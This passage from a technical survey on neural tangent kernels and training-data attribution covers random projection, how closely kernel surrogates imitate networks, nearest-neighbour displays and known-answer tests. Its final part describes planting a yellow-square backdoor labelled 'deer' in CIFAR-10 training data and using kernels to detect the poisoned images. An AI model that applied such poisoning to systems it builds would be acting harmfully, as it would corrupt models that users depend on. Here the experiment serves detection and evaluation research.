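The gradients take up even more space. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so storing one gradient per image and class would take about 22 TB. Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers with $K$ rows, where $K$ is much smaller than the number of parameters $P$. Engel and colleagues used $K=10{,}240$ in all their experiments, which reduces the 22 TB to about 20 GB. They projected the gradients for both the trace NTK and the pseudo-NTK.

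It may seem surprising that multiplying by random numbers preserves anything. Take one row $r$ of the matrix, with independent entries that have mean 0 and variance 1, such as coin flips between $+1$ and $-1$. For two gradients $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r\cdot u)(r\cdot v)\bigr]=\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[r_i r_j]\,u_i v_j=\sum_i u_i v_i=u\cdot v,$$

because the terms with $i\neq j$ average to zero. Each row thus gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the inner product. Averaging over $K$ rows reduces the noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. For two unrelated gradients of length 1 and $K=10{,}240$, the typical error is about 0.01.

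The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers every pair in a set at once. In the form given by Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, it concerns $n$ vectors, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a shortened length $k>8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$. Some linear map $R$ to $k$ dimensions then satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2\le\lVert Ru-Rv\rVert^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

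for every pair, and a suitably scaled random projection usually does the job. The original length of the vectors does not appear in the condition, so gradients from a model with a billion parameters need no more rows than gradients from a model with a million. What matters is the number of vectors, and that only through its logarithm. For 500,000 gradients and 10,240 rows, the formula gives a tolerance of about 10%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and most pairs do much better.

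The lemma is about distances, but the identity $u\cdot v=\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-\lVert u-v\rVert^2\bigr)$ extends it to inner products. The error scales with the lengths of the two vectors, not with their inner product. If two long gradients are almost perpendicular, their projected kernel value can be several times too large or have the wrong sign. The error analysis of Mahowald and colleagues assumes an error proportional to the kernel value, which the lemma doesn't guarantee. For attribution, the projection should reliably separate training examples with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, but it may rank two examples in the wrong order if their cosines differ by 0.005.

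Engel and colleagues compared the projected and unprojected trace NTK entry by entry and found that larger differences become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. They drew the exponential curve by eye and know of no proof for its shape. These are the computing times they report for a single A100 GPU:

| Network | Trace NTK | Projected trace NTK | Projected pseudo-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
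| BERT-base on CoLA | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |

CoLA is a set of sentences with labels for whether they are grammatical.

Projection saves far more time than the reduction in multiplications can explain. Computing the trace NTK directly takes about $N^2CP$ multiplications, and projecting all the gradients takes $NCKP$, so projection reduces the count by a factor of at most $N/K$. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 5, but the measured time fell by a factor of almost 350. The CoLA training set has 9,515 sentences, fewer than the 10,240 rows of the projection, so the projected version needs slightly more multiplications there, yet it ran about 3,300 times faster.

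Most of the difference presumably comes from memory and software. The projected gradients for CoLA take less than 1 GB and fit easily on a GPU, but the full ones would take about 8 TB. Engel and colleagues also used fast projection code by Park and colleagues, but computed the unprojected kernels layer by layer, which they now consider a poor choice. A better program might need far less than 389 hours. They recommend the projected trace NTK for networks with few outputs. It requires more computation as the number of outputs grows, so the projected pseudo-NTK may be the only practical option for models with very many outputs.

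Mahowald and colleagues reduce the computation further by calculating fewer gradients. They first replace the training set with a much smaller set of synthetic images, optimized so that the network's internal activations on them match those on the real images. This cuts the number of gradient calculations by a factor of 20 to 100. They then project the gradients and combine them into an even smaller number of synthetic gradients. They estimate that the full method takes four to six orders of magnitude less computation than the naive full kernel, and one or two orders less than projection alone.

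The kernels were highly redundant. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs, between 31 and 41 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in each class's kernel over the synthetic images. A kernel model built on five synthetic gradients classified 76% of test images correctly and matched the network's prediction on 78%.

These savings don't carry over directly to attribution, which Mahowald and colleagues did not test. Their final model gives weights to synthetic gradients that mix many images, so its terms don't correspond to individual training examples. The synthetic images could instead serve as reference points for approximating the kernel between real images, but that requires the kernel values between every real image and every synthetic one. Computing those values would again require a gradient for each real training example, which the synthetic images were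 meant to avoid.

### How closely the surrogates follow the network

For each test input, Engel and colleagues recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class and the probability that the surrogate gave to it. They compared the two lists with Kendall's $\tau$. This takes every pair of test inputs and checks whether the network and the surrogate agree on which of the two has the higher probability:

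$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{agreeing pairs}+\text{disagreeing pairs}}.$$

A $\tau$ of 0.776 means that the surrogate and the network rank about 89% of pairs in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0.630 means about 81%. Because $\tau$ depends only on order, a surrogate can have a $\tau$ of 1 and still be much less confident than the network throughout. In that case, a single increasing function converts one set of probabilities into the other.

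They chose Kendall's $\tau$ over the ordinary (Pearson) correlation because of a thought experiment. Suppose two unrelated classifiers are both nearly always right on a balanced two-class problem, with outputs close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other. Their Pearson correlation is almost 1 simply because both are accurate. Their Kendall's $\tau$ is about 0.5, because they order pairs from different classes the same way but agree on the order of pairs from the same class only by chance.

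Recording the probability of the *correct* class removes this particular effect, but two unrelated networks would probably still both be less confident on blurry or unusual images, which would raise $\tau$ above zero. The natural baseline is the $\tau$ between two networks trained from different random starting points, which Engel and colleagues don't report. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether 0.776 indicates a close imitation, though the kernels can still be compared with each other.

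They also report how often the network and the surrogate gave the same wrong answer, as a fraction of the test inputs that at least one of them got wrong. The BERT figures are averages over four fine-tuned models, with standard errors.

| Kernel | ResNet18: $\tau$ | ResNet18: shared mistakes | BERT: $\tau$ | BERT: shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 ± 0.009 | 0.67 ± 0.02 |
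| Trace NTK, not scaled to a cosine | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 ± 0.009 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| All-layer embedding kernel | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
| Last-layer kernel | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

The trace NTK has the highest $\tau$ on both networks, and projecting it lowers $\tau$ only slightly. The all-layer embedding kernel nearly matches it on ResNet18 but is far behind on BERT. The last-layer kernel trails by 0.15 on ResNet18 and by 0.29 on BERT.

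Engel and colleagues also fitted trace-NTK surrogates to several other networks, without comparing them with other kernels. $\tau$ ranged from 0.700 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 to 0.882 for small convolutional networks on two classes of clothing images. BERT's $\tau$ in these results was 0.78 ± 0.02 rather than 0.809, which suggests that $\tau$ varies somewhat more between runs of the procedure than the standard errors imply.

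### How much depends on the set-up

The main comparison includes only one ResNet18, so its results have no error bars. Engel and colleagues trained 100 copies of each smaller network, and the standard errors of 0.003 to 0.007 correspond to a spread of about 0.03 to 0.07 between copies. If ResNet18 varies by a similar amount, the trace NTK's lead of 0.008 over the all-layer embedding kernel is too small to be meaningful, but its lead of 0.146 over the last-layer kernel is probably real. On BERT, its lead over the last-layer kernel is several times the standard errors.

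Scaling to a cosine matters about as much as the choice of kernel. Without it, the trace NTK falls to 0.658 on ResNet18 and 0.5 on BERT, roughly level with the last-layer kernel, which was scaled. So the earlier layers' gradients gave no visible advantage until Engel and colleagues divided out the gradients' lengths. They say this scaling stops training examples with very long gradients from dominating, always gives identical inputs a score of 1, and keeps the features in a small range, where fitting procedures generally work better.

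The scaling divides each kernel value by the gradient lengths of the training example and the test input. In principle, dividing by the training example's length doesn't change what the surrogate can express, since the fitted weight can absorb it. Dividing by the test input's length, which the weights can't absorb, multiplies all the kernel values for that input by the same number. Apart from the effect of the constant $b$, this changes the surrogate's confidence but not its predicted class, which would explain why the scaling has a large effect on $\tau$ and almost none on accuracy.

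On BERT, however, the last-layer surrogate has the highest overlap in mistakes with the network, at 0.91, while the trace NTK reaches only 0.67. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this measure makes it less clear which kernel is best. On ResNet18, the all-layer embedding kernel has the highest overlap, and the trace NTK and last-layer kernel are close to each other.

The last-layer kernel should do well at imitation. As in the decomposition by Yeh and colleagues, a surrogate on the unscaled last-layer kernel reproduces the network exactly, with a $\tau$ of 1, if its weighted sums of training embeddings equal the last layer's weights $V$. Imitation only requires that such surrogate weights exist, however the network was trained. They almost certainly exist for ResNet18, which has 512 numbers in its final embedding $h(x)$ and 50,000 training images. With the cosine scaling, the closest equivalent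 is $Vh(x)$ divided by the length of $h(x)$, which picks much the same classes but distorts the confidence. This may partly explain why the last-layer surrogate on BERT shares nearly all of the network's mistakes but orders its confidence poorly.

The last-layer kernel's low $\tau$ therefore comes from the scaling and from how the weights were fitted, not from anything missing in the embeddings. A kernel model must imitate the network closely for its attributions to explain the network's output, but a high $\tau$ can't establish that they credit the right training examples. For example, the unscaled last-layer kernel allows perfect imitation, yet its attributions ignore how the training examples shaped the embeddings.

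The choice of labels also matters. Fitting a surrogate to the true labels trains it to classify well, and any resemblance to the network is a by-product. In an appendix, Engel and colleagues repeated the comparison with surrogates fitted to the network's outputs. Tsai and colleagues had fitted surrogates this way earlier, and Mahowald and colleagues did so later.

| Kernel | ResNet18: $\tau$ | BERT: $\tau$ |
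|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.442 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.444 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.671 | 0.43 ± 0.04 |
| All-layer embedding kernel | 0.472 | 0.40 ± 0.04 |
| Last-layer kernel | 0.629 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |

On ResNet18, the order reverses. The last-layer kernel's value barely changes, the trace NTK drops far below it, and the projected pseudo-NTK moves from last place to first. On BERT, the trace NTK still leads the last-layer kernel, but by a smaller margin.

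Oddly, most surrogates imitate the network worse when they are fitted to its outputs than when they are fitted to the true labels. Engel and colleagues speculate that using the true labels gives the surrogate and the network the same optimization problem, which leads them to similar solutions. Alternatively, the fitting procedure may not have come close to the best available weights. In either case, the ResNet18 result shows that the trace NTK's advantage there depends on fitting the surrogate to the true labels, which is arguably the less natural choice when the aim is to imitate the network.

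All these figures describe ordinary test inputs. Kernel models and networks behave differently under adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a classifier. Engel and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and fitted a support vector machine to each network's tangent kernel. When they attacked both directly, the kernel models were much more vulnerable than the networks. They also attacked each model with images designed to fool the other, and with images designed to fool independently trained models. As the changes got larger, the kernel models' errors again grew differently from the networks'. They believe the linear surrogates in the main comparison have the same weakness, though they did not attack those.

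The surrogate's attributions can mislead even for ordinary images. One test photograph shows a horse and its handler in front of a trailer. The network correctly classified it as "horse", with "truck" a close second, but the trace-NTK surrogate classified it as "truck", so the surrogate's attributions for that photograph explain a decision the network did not make.

### Contributions from thousands of examples

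With the trace NTK, the surrogate's predictions come from small contributions by many training images. Engel and colleagues plotted the contributions of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to the scores of selected test images. In each case, the average contribution of a class lay within the middle half of that class's contributions, so a few extreme images could not have produced it. The highest-scoring images contributed only a small part of the total. For example, if 5,000 dog images each add 0.002 to the "dog" score, they add 10 in total, so a single dog image that adds 0.05 makes little difference.

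They conclude that showing people only the top few training images, without the rest of the distribution, can be misleading. For example, the network mistakenly labelled a white inflatable boat "frog". In the trace-NTK surrogate, cat images made the strongest positive contribution to any class, in support of "cat", but images from other classes counted against "cat" strongly enough to leave "frog" with the highest score. A short list of the most similar images would not show this cancellation between thousands of small terms.

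This seems to contradict the results for datamodels, where a small number of training examples tend to have most of the influence. Datamodels predict a retrained network's output on a test input from the list of examples it was trained on, so they estimate how the output changes when examples are left out of training. The surrogate's attributions instead divide up the score that an already trained model gives. These quantities can differ greatly if many training examples are alike.

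In kernel regression, the difference between a training example's contribution and its counterfactual effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the training set contains $m$ identical copies of one image, each with target 1, and the test input is that same image. Let all the kernel values be 1 and the ridge term be $\lambda$. By symmetry, every copy gets the same weight, $1/(m+\lambda)$, and the prediction is $m/(m+\lambda)$. With $m=100$ and $\lambda=1$, the prediction is 0.9901 and each copy contributes 0.0099. If we remove one copy and refit, the prediction is 0.9900. The copy's counterfactual effect is therefore 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than its contribution, because refitting increases the weights of the other 99 copies and makes up for nearly all of the loss. With a single copy, the contribution and the counterfactual effect are both 0.5.

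The 5,000 dog images in the earlier example are not identical, but they can partly replace one another in the same way. Each may contribute to the score even though removing it would have almost no effect. A rare image without substitutes, such as a near-duplicate of a test photograph showing an unusual pose, may contribute only slightly more than a typical dog image, yet removing it may have one of the largest effects. Many images can therefore contribute to a prediction even when only a few would change it much if removed.

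The two methods also push the number of influential examples in opposite directions. Datamodels are usually fitted with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which favours short lists of influential examples. Engel and colleagues attribute the spread of contributions across many examples in their method to cosine scaling, since the pattern changed for every kernel when they left the scaling out. The number of examples that appear to matter depends partly on these choices, so a count from either method means little unless it is reported with the question the method is used to answer.

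## What the top-ranked examples share: concepts, classes or pixels

A surrogate can closely match a network's confidence without showing which training images its kernel treats as similar, so one has to look at the images to find out. For each of eleven CIFAR-10 test photographs, Engel and colleagues displayed the five training images that each kernel rates most similar. In their reading, the trace NTK's choices reflect "conceptual similarities" more than the last-layer kernel's do, while the all-layer embedding kernel's choices reflect background pixel values. The all-layer kernel's formula plausibly explains why it matches backgrounds. The claim about concepts is less certain, because what the trace NTK's choices share with the test photograph is mostly pose or outline.

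### Eleven photographs and their neighbours

The kernels come from the same ResNet18 as in the surrogate comparison. These are the patterns that Engel and colleagues point out:

| Test photograph | Network's answer | What the nearest training images share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and handler in front of a trailer | horse | Many show animals in profile |
| Silver car | car | Many look like other crops of the same picture |
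| Bird with spread wings, blue sky | bird | Many show birds in similar flight, also against blue sky |
| Puppy facing the camera, pink background | dog | Many dogs face the camera; the all-layer embedding kernel favours pink pictures |
| Dog with blurry text above it | dog | Trace NTK: mostly animals with white fur, looking the other way |
| Bird on a wire that crosses the picture diagonally | plane (wrong) | Trace NTK: diagonal shapes, often in pictures of other things |
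| Car on a raised platform, white sky | bird (wrong) | Trace NTK: large birds with round black bodies and thin legs |
| Person sitting on the nose of a plane | horse (wrong) | Trace NTK: people riding horses |
| Boat on grass; large bird; inflatable boat | plane; deer; frog (all wrong) | No clear pattern |

The person on the plane is the best evidence that the top-ranked examples share a concept. The network mistook the scene for a horse, and the trace NTK retrieved riders, which suggests that the network associates "horse" with a person sitting on top of something large. But at 32 by 32 pixels, a rider is also an upright patch above a long one, so the match could come from shape alone. The other examples are harder to call conceptual, because a diagonal line is layout, white fur is a colour, and a round black bird on thin legs resembles a car on a platform only in silhouette. It is more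 accurate to say that the trace NTK finds pictures with a similar arrangement, sometimes from a class that is neither the true one nor the predicted one.

Several of the photographs don't help distinguish the kernels, because any sensible similarity measure should find another crop of the same silver car, and a flying bird against a blue sky matches other such pictures in subject, pose and background. None of the captions describes what the last-layer kernel retrieved. Engel and colleagues mainly say they expect that kernel to rate the test image as highly similar to all training images of the predicted class. The network misclassified six of the eleven photographs, and for three of those they found no pattern, which they concede may be a weakness of this kind of display.

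Eleven photographs from one network are also a very small sample. The grids are labelled with the kernels' names, so readers know which kernel is supposed to find concepts. Engel and colleagues did not test with human subjects. A stronger test would hide the names, draw test images at random, and ask people to rate shared subject, pose and background separately.

Even then, the ratings would measure resemblance, not influence, because the grids rank training images by kernel value alone, without the fitted weights. The neighbours of the horse in front of the trailer include many animals in profile, so a reader could not predict from them that the surrogate would answer "truck". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines retrieval as listing the training data that a language model's own encoder places closest to an output. The paper explicitly makes no claim about influence,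 which would require estimating the results of retraining.

A match in pixels isn't necessarily a mistake either. Engel and colleagues repeated the display with a second network, trained partly on pictures with an added yellow square and the label "deer". This network classifies nearly every picture with the square as a deer. A kernel that matches such pictures by a few yellow pixels therefore reflects what the network learned, even if the resemblance looks shallow to a person.

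### Why the all-layer embedding kernel matches backgrounds

Engel and colleagues suspect that the pink backgrounds come from their choice of layers. The kernel adds up the inner products of activations from 49 places in the ResNet18 and scales only the total, so a layer with more activations can contribute more. They give the layers' names but not their sizes, which can be worked out from the architecture. The figures below assume that the first convolution keeps the full 32 by 32 resolution, as versions of ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 usually do.

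| Part of the network | Numbers per output | Outputs in the sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution and its normalization | 65,536 | 2 | 131,072 |
| Pooling | 16,384 | 1 | 16,384 |
| First group of layers | 16,384 | 11 | 180,224 |
| Second group | 8,192 | 11 | 90,112 |
| Third group | 4,096 | 11 | 45,056 |
| Fourth group | 2,048 | 11 | 22,528 |
| Final embedding | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| Class scores | 10 | 1 | 10 |

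The final embedding supplies about 0.1% of the numbers, while everything up to the end of the first group supplies 67%. These counts are only a rough guide to each layer's weight, because the activations also differ in magnitude. Normalization layers give their outputs a roughly comparable spread, so among those layers, the ones with more outputs should dominate.

Early convolutional activations also keep their positions, so the inner product compares each position in one image with the same position in the other. If both images have a pink background, the same filters respond in the same way at hundreds of positions, and those matches add up. The puppy contributes less because it fills fewer positions and rarely lines up with a puppy in the other image.

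Other networks show a similar progression from layer to layer. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) searched 100,000 images for the nearest neighbours of an image of a sporting dog, using the cosine similarity of activations at different depths. In early layers the neighbours shared low-level features, and in deeper layers they were four-legged mammals, often dogs. The exception was iGPT, whose late-layer neighbours had no clear similarity in meaning.

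So the choice of layers does seem to be part of the cause, as suspected, and their weighting probably contributes as much. Taking the cosine within each layer before adding would give all 49 outputs equal weight. The share of the fourth group and everything after it would rise from about 5% to 27%, which would presumably reduce the influence of backgrounds. The pixel finding doesn't apply to the last-layer kernel, which uses only the 512 numbers of the final embedding.

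### Neural collapse in the last layer

Engel and colleagues suspect that the last-layer kernel has the opposite problem and has lost too much detail. They refer to neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues after a classifier gets almost all its training examples right, the final embeddings in each class move close to the class average. A terrier and a poodle end up with nearly the same embedding because the correct output for both is "dog". If the collapse were complete, all training dogs would have the same last-layer kernel similarity to any given dog.

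What happens before that point depends on the scaling. Write $\mu$ for the average dog embedding, $\mu+\varepsilon$ for the test photograph and $\mu+\varepsilon_i$ for a training dog. Their inner product is

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\mu\cdot\varepsilon+\mu\cdot\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon_i .$$

Only $\mu\cdot\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon_i$ differ between training dogs, and only $\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon_i$ depends on both the training dog and the test photograph. If all deviations shrink by a factor of 10, $\mu\cdot\varepsilon_i$ shrinks by a factor of 10 but $\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon_i$ shrinks by a factor of 100. As the deviations keep shrinking, $\mu\cdot\varepsilon_i$ determines the ranking, and the same few training dogs rank highest for every dog photograph.

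The cosine behaves differently. Suppose the class average is $(10,0)$, the test dog is $(10,2)$, and two training dogs are A $=(10,1.5)$ and B $=(10.5,-1.5)$. A differs from the average in the same direction as the test dog does.

| | Inner product with A | Inner product with B | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 103 | 102 | 0.9988 | 0.9430 |
| Deviations ten times smaller | 100.03 | 100.47 | 0.99999 | 0.9994 |

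After the shrinking, B scores higher than A by inner product, but A still scores higher by cosine, though by a much smaller margin. Engel and colleagues used cosine, so a collapse that shrank all variation within a class equally would leave their five nearest dogs nearly unchanged, and a top-five display doesn't show the margins. Neural collapse explains the difference between the kernels only if it removes some kinds of variation more than others. It might, for instance, erase a dog's pose but keep whatever makes some dogs look slightly like cats. That seems plausible, but Engel and colleagues say only that they believe the explanation. They didn't measure how much variation remains within each class or what it encodes.

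The tangent kernel contains the same last-layer term, so collapse affects it too. Its other terms use the activations of earlier layers, which should still differ between a dog in profile and one facing the camera.

### How training changes the tangent kernel

Classes also become more prominent in the tangent kernel. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) compared it during training with a kernel built from the labels, and found that the alignment between the two tracked training progress across several architectures. Fort and colleagues (2020) found that the kernel changes fastest near the start of training, so much of the change seems to happen early, as in Long's experiments. The difference between a trace NTK that finds concepts and a last-layer kernel that finds classes is therefore one of degree, and probably depends on how long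 the network has trained.

This drift is another reason not to treat the final kernel's nearest images as the most influential ones. Guo and colleagues start from a theorem that Pedro Domingos proved in 2020. In gradient descent with very small steps on the average loss, the trained network's output is

$$f(x;\theta_T)=f(x;\theta_0)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f}\,dt,$$

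where $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$ and the derivative of the loss $L_i$ is also taken at that time. This adds up the one-step effects of each example over the whole of training. An image that resembled the test photograph only in the first few epochs, when losses were large, could contribute more than any of the five nearest images at the end.

Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the expected output of networks trained on random batches, including those trained with the Adam optimizer. The error approaches zero as the step size does. Their proofs require smooth networks, so they don't cover a ResNet18, which uses ReLU units.

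### Features in the kernel's eigenvectors

In very small networks, researchers can compare the kernel with features they know in advance. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, did this by splitting the kernel into eigenvectors:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_m \lambda_m\,v_m(x)\,v_m(x').$$

Each eigenvector $v_m$ assigns a number to every example, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ determines how much that number counts towards the similarity. If the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features of the inputs, two examples with a high kernel value are likely to share those features.

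One of the networks learned to add two whole numbers modulo 29. It learned all the training sums first, and its accuracy on the test sums jumped from 0% to 100% only around epoch 90, a delayed generalization called grokking. After training, the kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. In the group with the larger eigenvalues, each eigenvector depended on only one of the two numbers. This group came from the first layer and existed before training. The eigenvectors in the other group depended on the sum or difference of the two numbers, and this group appeared exactly when the test accuracy jumped.

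Before the jump, the kernel mostly reflects shared inputs, so 3 + 5 resembles 3 + 20. Afterwards it also reflects shared answers, so 3 + 5 can resemble 1 + 7. This is a very clear example of a tangent kernel coming to reflect a concept during training. But the similarity by shared inputs remains, and it still has the larger eigenvalues.

Lin also matches the group from the first layer to the waves (sines and cosines) that the network uses to do the addition. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the group can represent any function of either input alone. Describing every function of one number from 0 to 28, apart from a constant, takes 28 dimensions, so two numbers take exactly 56. Recovering the individual waves also takes an extra rotation that favours smooth functions.

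The other network had to reproduce 50 synthetic features through a hidden layer with fewer units, as few as 10. The leading 50 eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one, but only after Lin rescaled the kernel in a way that brings out the less important features. With the theoretically recommended rescaling, the leading eigenvectors matched mainly the important features.

The closest evidence for real photographs comes from a relative of the tangent kernel. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, 2025) measures how the losses on two examples vary together under random perturbations of a trained network's parameters that keep the overall loss low. For small perturbations of equal size in every direction, this covariance would be proportional to the inner product of the two loss gradients, so the method is close to a tangent kernel that includes labels. For the image classifier Inception-v1, the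 kernel's structure aligned with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, with terriers under dogs and dogs under mammals.

The WordNet comparison is a better test of concepts than inspecting grids of images, because WordNet was built independently of the network. It is not conclusive, since things that are close in WordNet often look alike too. It also tests relations between classes, whereas the disagreement over CIFAR-10 is largely about similarity within a class, such as which dogs resemble each other.

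### Shared wording and shared behaviour in text

Surface similarity is easier to measure in text, because one can count shared words. Grosse and colleagues (2023) reported in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the most influential training passages for smaller language models mostly overlapped with the query in wording, while those for larger models were more often related by theme. Their scores come from influence functions, so the trend may not hold for plain tangent-kernel similarity.

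Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods directly. These included inner products of loss gradients, similarity of the final layer's activations at the last token, similarity under separate text-embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. For each test text, they drew random pairs of training documents and checked how well one method's scores predicted which document another method ranked higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

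Two gradient methods usually predicted each other's selections with over 75% accuracy, but accuracy between gradients and the final layer was at most 65%. The only methods of different kinds to exceed 65% were word overlap and the separate embedding models, so those embeddings seem to follow wording more closely than loss gradients do. These patterns were stable across model sizes. That doesn't contradict Grosse and colleagues, since two methods could both become more abstract as models grow without agreeing any better.

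Schoenegger and Roth also read the top five documents in 60 comparisons between four of the twelve methods. For each pair of methods and each dataset, they picked one test text with the most overlap between the two lists and one with the least, so the cases are extremes. Word overlap often picked up repeated prompt templates. Loss gradients, final-layer activations and one of the separate embedding models sometimes grouped texts by behaviour instead. For example, they placed refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the two share no topic. On mathematics and programming tasks, the methods tended to agree on texts that break a problem down in similar ways.

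In these language models, final-layer activations, like gradients, can group texts by what the model should do with them, even though the two methods usually rank the training data differently. The comparison used loss gradients and models fine-tuned through small add-on matrices, so a tangent kernel over all the parameters might give different results.

*Concept Influence* (2026) argues that standard influence functions, when used to explain a single output, often return training data that resembles the query only in syntax. It still uses gradients, but replaces the model's output with a direction in the activations that represents a concept. A simple classifier trained on those activations can supply this direction. If the direction is $v$ and the activations are $h(x)$, the gradient becomes $\nabla_\theta\,(v\cdot h(x))$. The choice of output could matter just as much for the tangent kernel.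 Ranking training sentences by the gradient for a comma the model wrote would presumably favour those with similar punctuation, whatever they are about.

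## Tests with known answers: planted backdoors and class labels

A known-answer test defines a good match in advance, instead of leaving that to whoever looks through the nearest neighbours. Researchers either plant a cause in the training data, such as a visual trigger with a false label, or use something they already know, such as the class of each image. They then count how often a method ranks the expected training examples first. The examples with a planted trigger are known to cause the behaviour, because the model wouldn't react to the trigger without them. Tests that use class labels only assume that other cat pictures matter most for a cat picture.

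### A yellow square that means "deer"

In one test of this kind, Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and labeled those images "deer". They then trained a convolutional network with about 820,000 parameters on the whole set. The resulting network has a backdoor: it behaves normally until a picture contains the yellow square, which it then labels "deer".

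They then used each kernel to detect poisoned test images, following a procedure by Shan and colleagues (2022). For each test image, they looked up the five training images with the highest kernel values and flagged the test image if at least three were poisoned. One test set was clean, and the other had a square on every image. Precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that were flagged. The last column gives Kendall's $\tau$, computed on the poisoned images, between the network and a surrogate model fitted with the same kernel.

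| Kernel | Precision | Recall | Surrogate's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.569 |
| Trace NTK, not scaled to a cosine | 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.125 |
| Projected trace NTK | 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.418 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.665 |
| All-layer embedding kernel | 99.71% | 100.00% | 0.261 |
| Last-layer kernel | 1.65% | 50.61% | 0.454 |

The all-layer embedding kernel does almost as well as the tangent kernels. With 10,000 poisoned images, its precision corresponds to about 29 false alarms, against about one for the trace NTK. The main gap is therefore between the last-layer embedding kernel and all the others, not between embeddings and gradients. The all-layer kernel probably does well because, like the tangent kernels, it includes the early layers, which respond directly to a yellow square. Engel and colleagues did not try a kernel that compares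 raw pixels. If that also worked, success on this test would be little evidence that a kernel reflects what the network learned.

How well a kernel detects poisoned images also depends little on how closely its surrogate imitates the network. The unscaled trace NTK detects almost every poisoned image, even though its surrogate barely tracks the network's confidence on those images.

### The last-layer result doesn't add up

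The last-layer kernel's two percentages can't both be right. A recall of 50.61% means that the kernel flagged about 5,061 of the 10,000 poisoned images. Precision is lowest if it also flagged all 10,000 clean images, and even then it would be

$$\frac{5{,}061}{5{,}061+10{,}000}\approx 34\%.$$

A precision of 1.65% would require about 300,000 false positives, thirty times the number of clean images. Test sets of different sizes wouldn't explain this, because Engel and colleagues define precision using the true and false positive rates, and under that definition it can't fall below 34%, whatever the set sizes.

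The precision and recall figures may have been swapped. A recall of 1.65% would be 165 poisoned images, and if the kernel also flagged 161 clean ones, its precision would be 165/326, or 50.61%, which matches the other figure. This match is only suggestive, because a randomly chosen precision would fit some whole number of false alarms this closely about 6% of the time. If the figures were swapped, the kernel flagged poisoned and clean images at almost the same rate. It would also have been only slightly better than a random draw at finding poisoned neighbours, since five training images drawn at random would include at least three poisoned ones 0.9% of the time.

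Neural collapse, the loss of variation within a class, wouldn't produce either version. About 9,500 training images are labelled "deer", and 5,000 of them are poisoned. If all 9,500 had the same embedding, the five nearest neighbours of a poisoned test image would be a random draw from this group, and at least three would be poisoned about 55% of the time. That is close to the printed recall, but almost all of the kernel's false alarms would then be for clean deer, and its precision would be about 91%.

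Another result in the same experiment looks wrong. On poisoned images, the last-layer surrogate gave the label "deer" so rarely that its accuracy was 81 percentage points below the network's. But the earlier comparison of surrogates showed that a well-fitted surrogate on the final embeddings should be able to pick much the same classes as the network. The problem is probably in how the surrogate was fitted or how the embeddings were computed. Somebody should rerun the experiment before anyone cites it as evidence that last-layer similarity misses backdoors.

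### Three minimum requirements for similarity

The class labels of an ordinary dataset provide known answers without any planting. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, used them to compare 14 similarity measures on two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of tables. They were interested in explanations of the form "this is a cat because it resembles these training cats", and proposed three tests that any measure should pass:

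- **Randomization test.** Rank the training examples by similarity to a test input, once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialized one. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero, since otherwise the measure mostly ignores what the network learned.
- **Same-class test.** The most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicts for the test input.
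- **Same-subclass test.** Merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train on those. For a correctly classified test input, the most similar training example should come from the same original class. If cats and frogs are both in class A, the nearest neighbour of a cat should be a cat.

The scores for the last two tests are average success rates over all the experiments.

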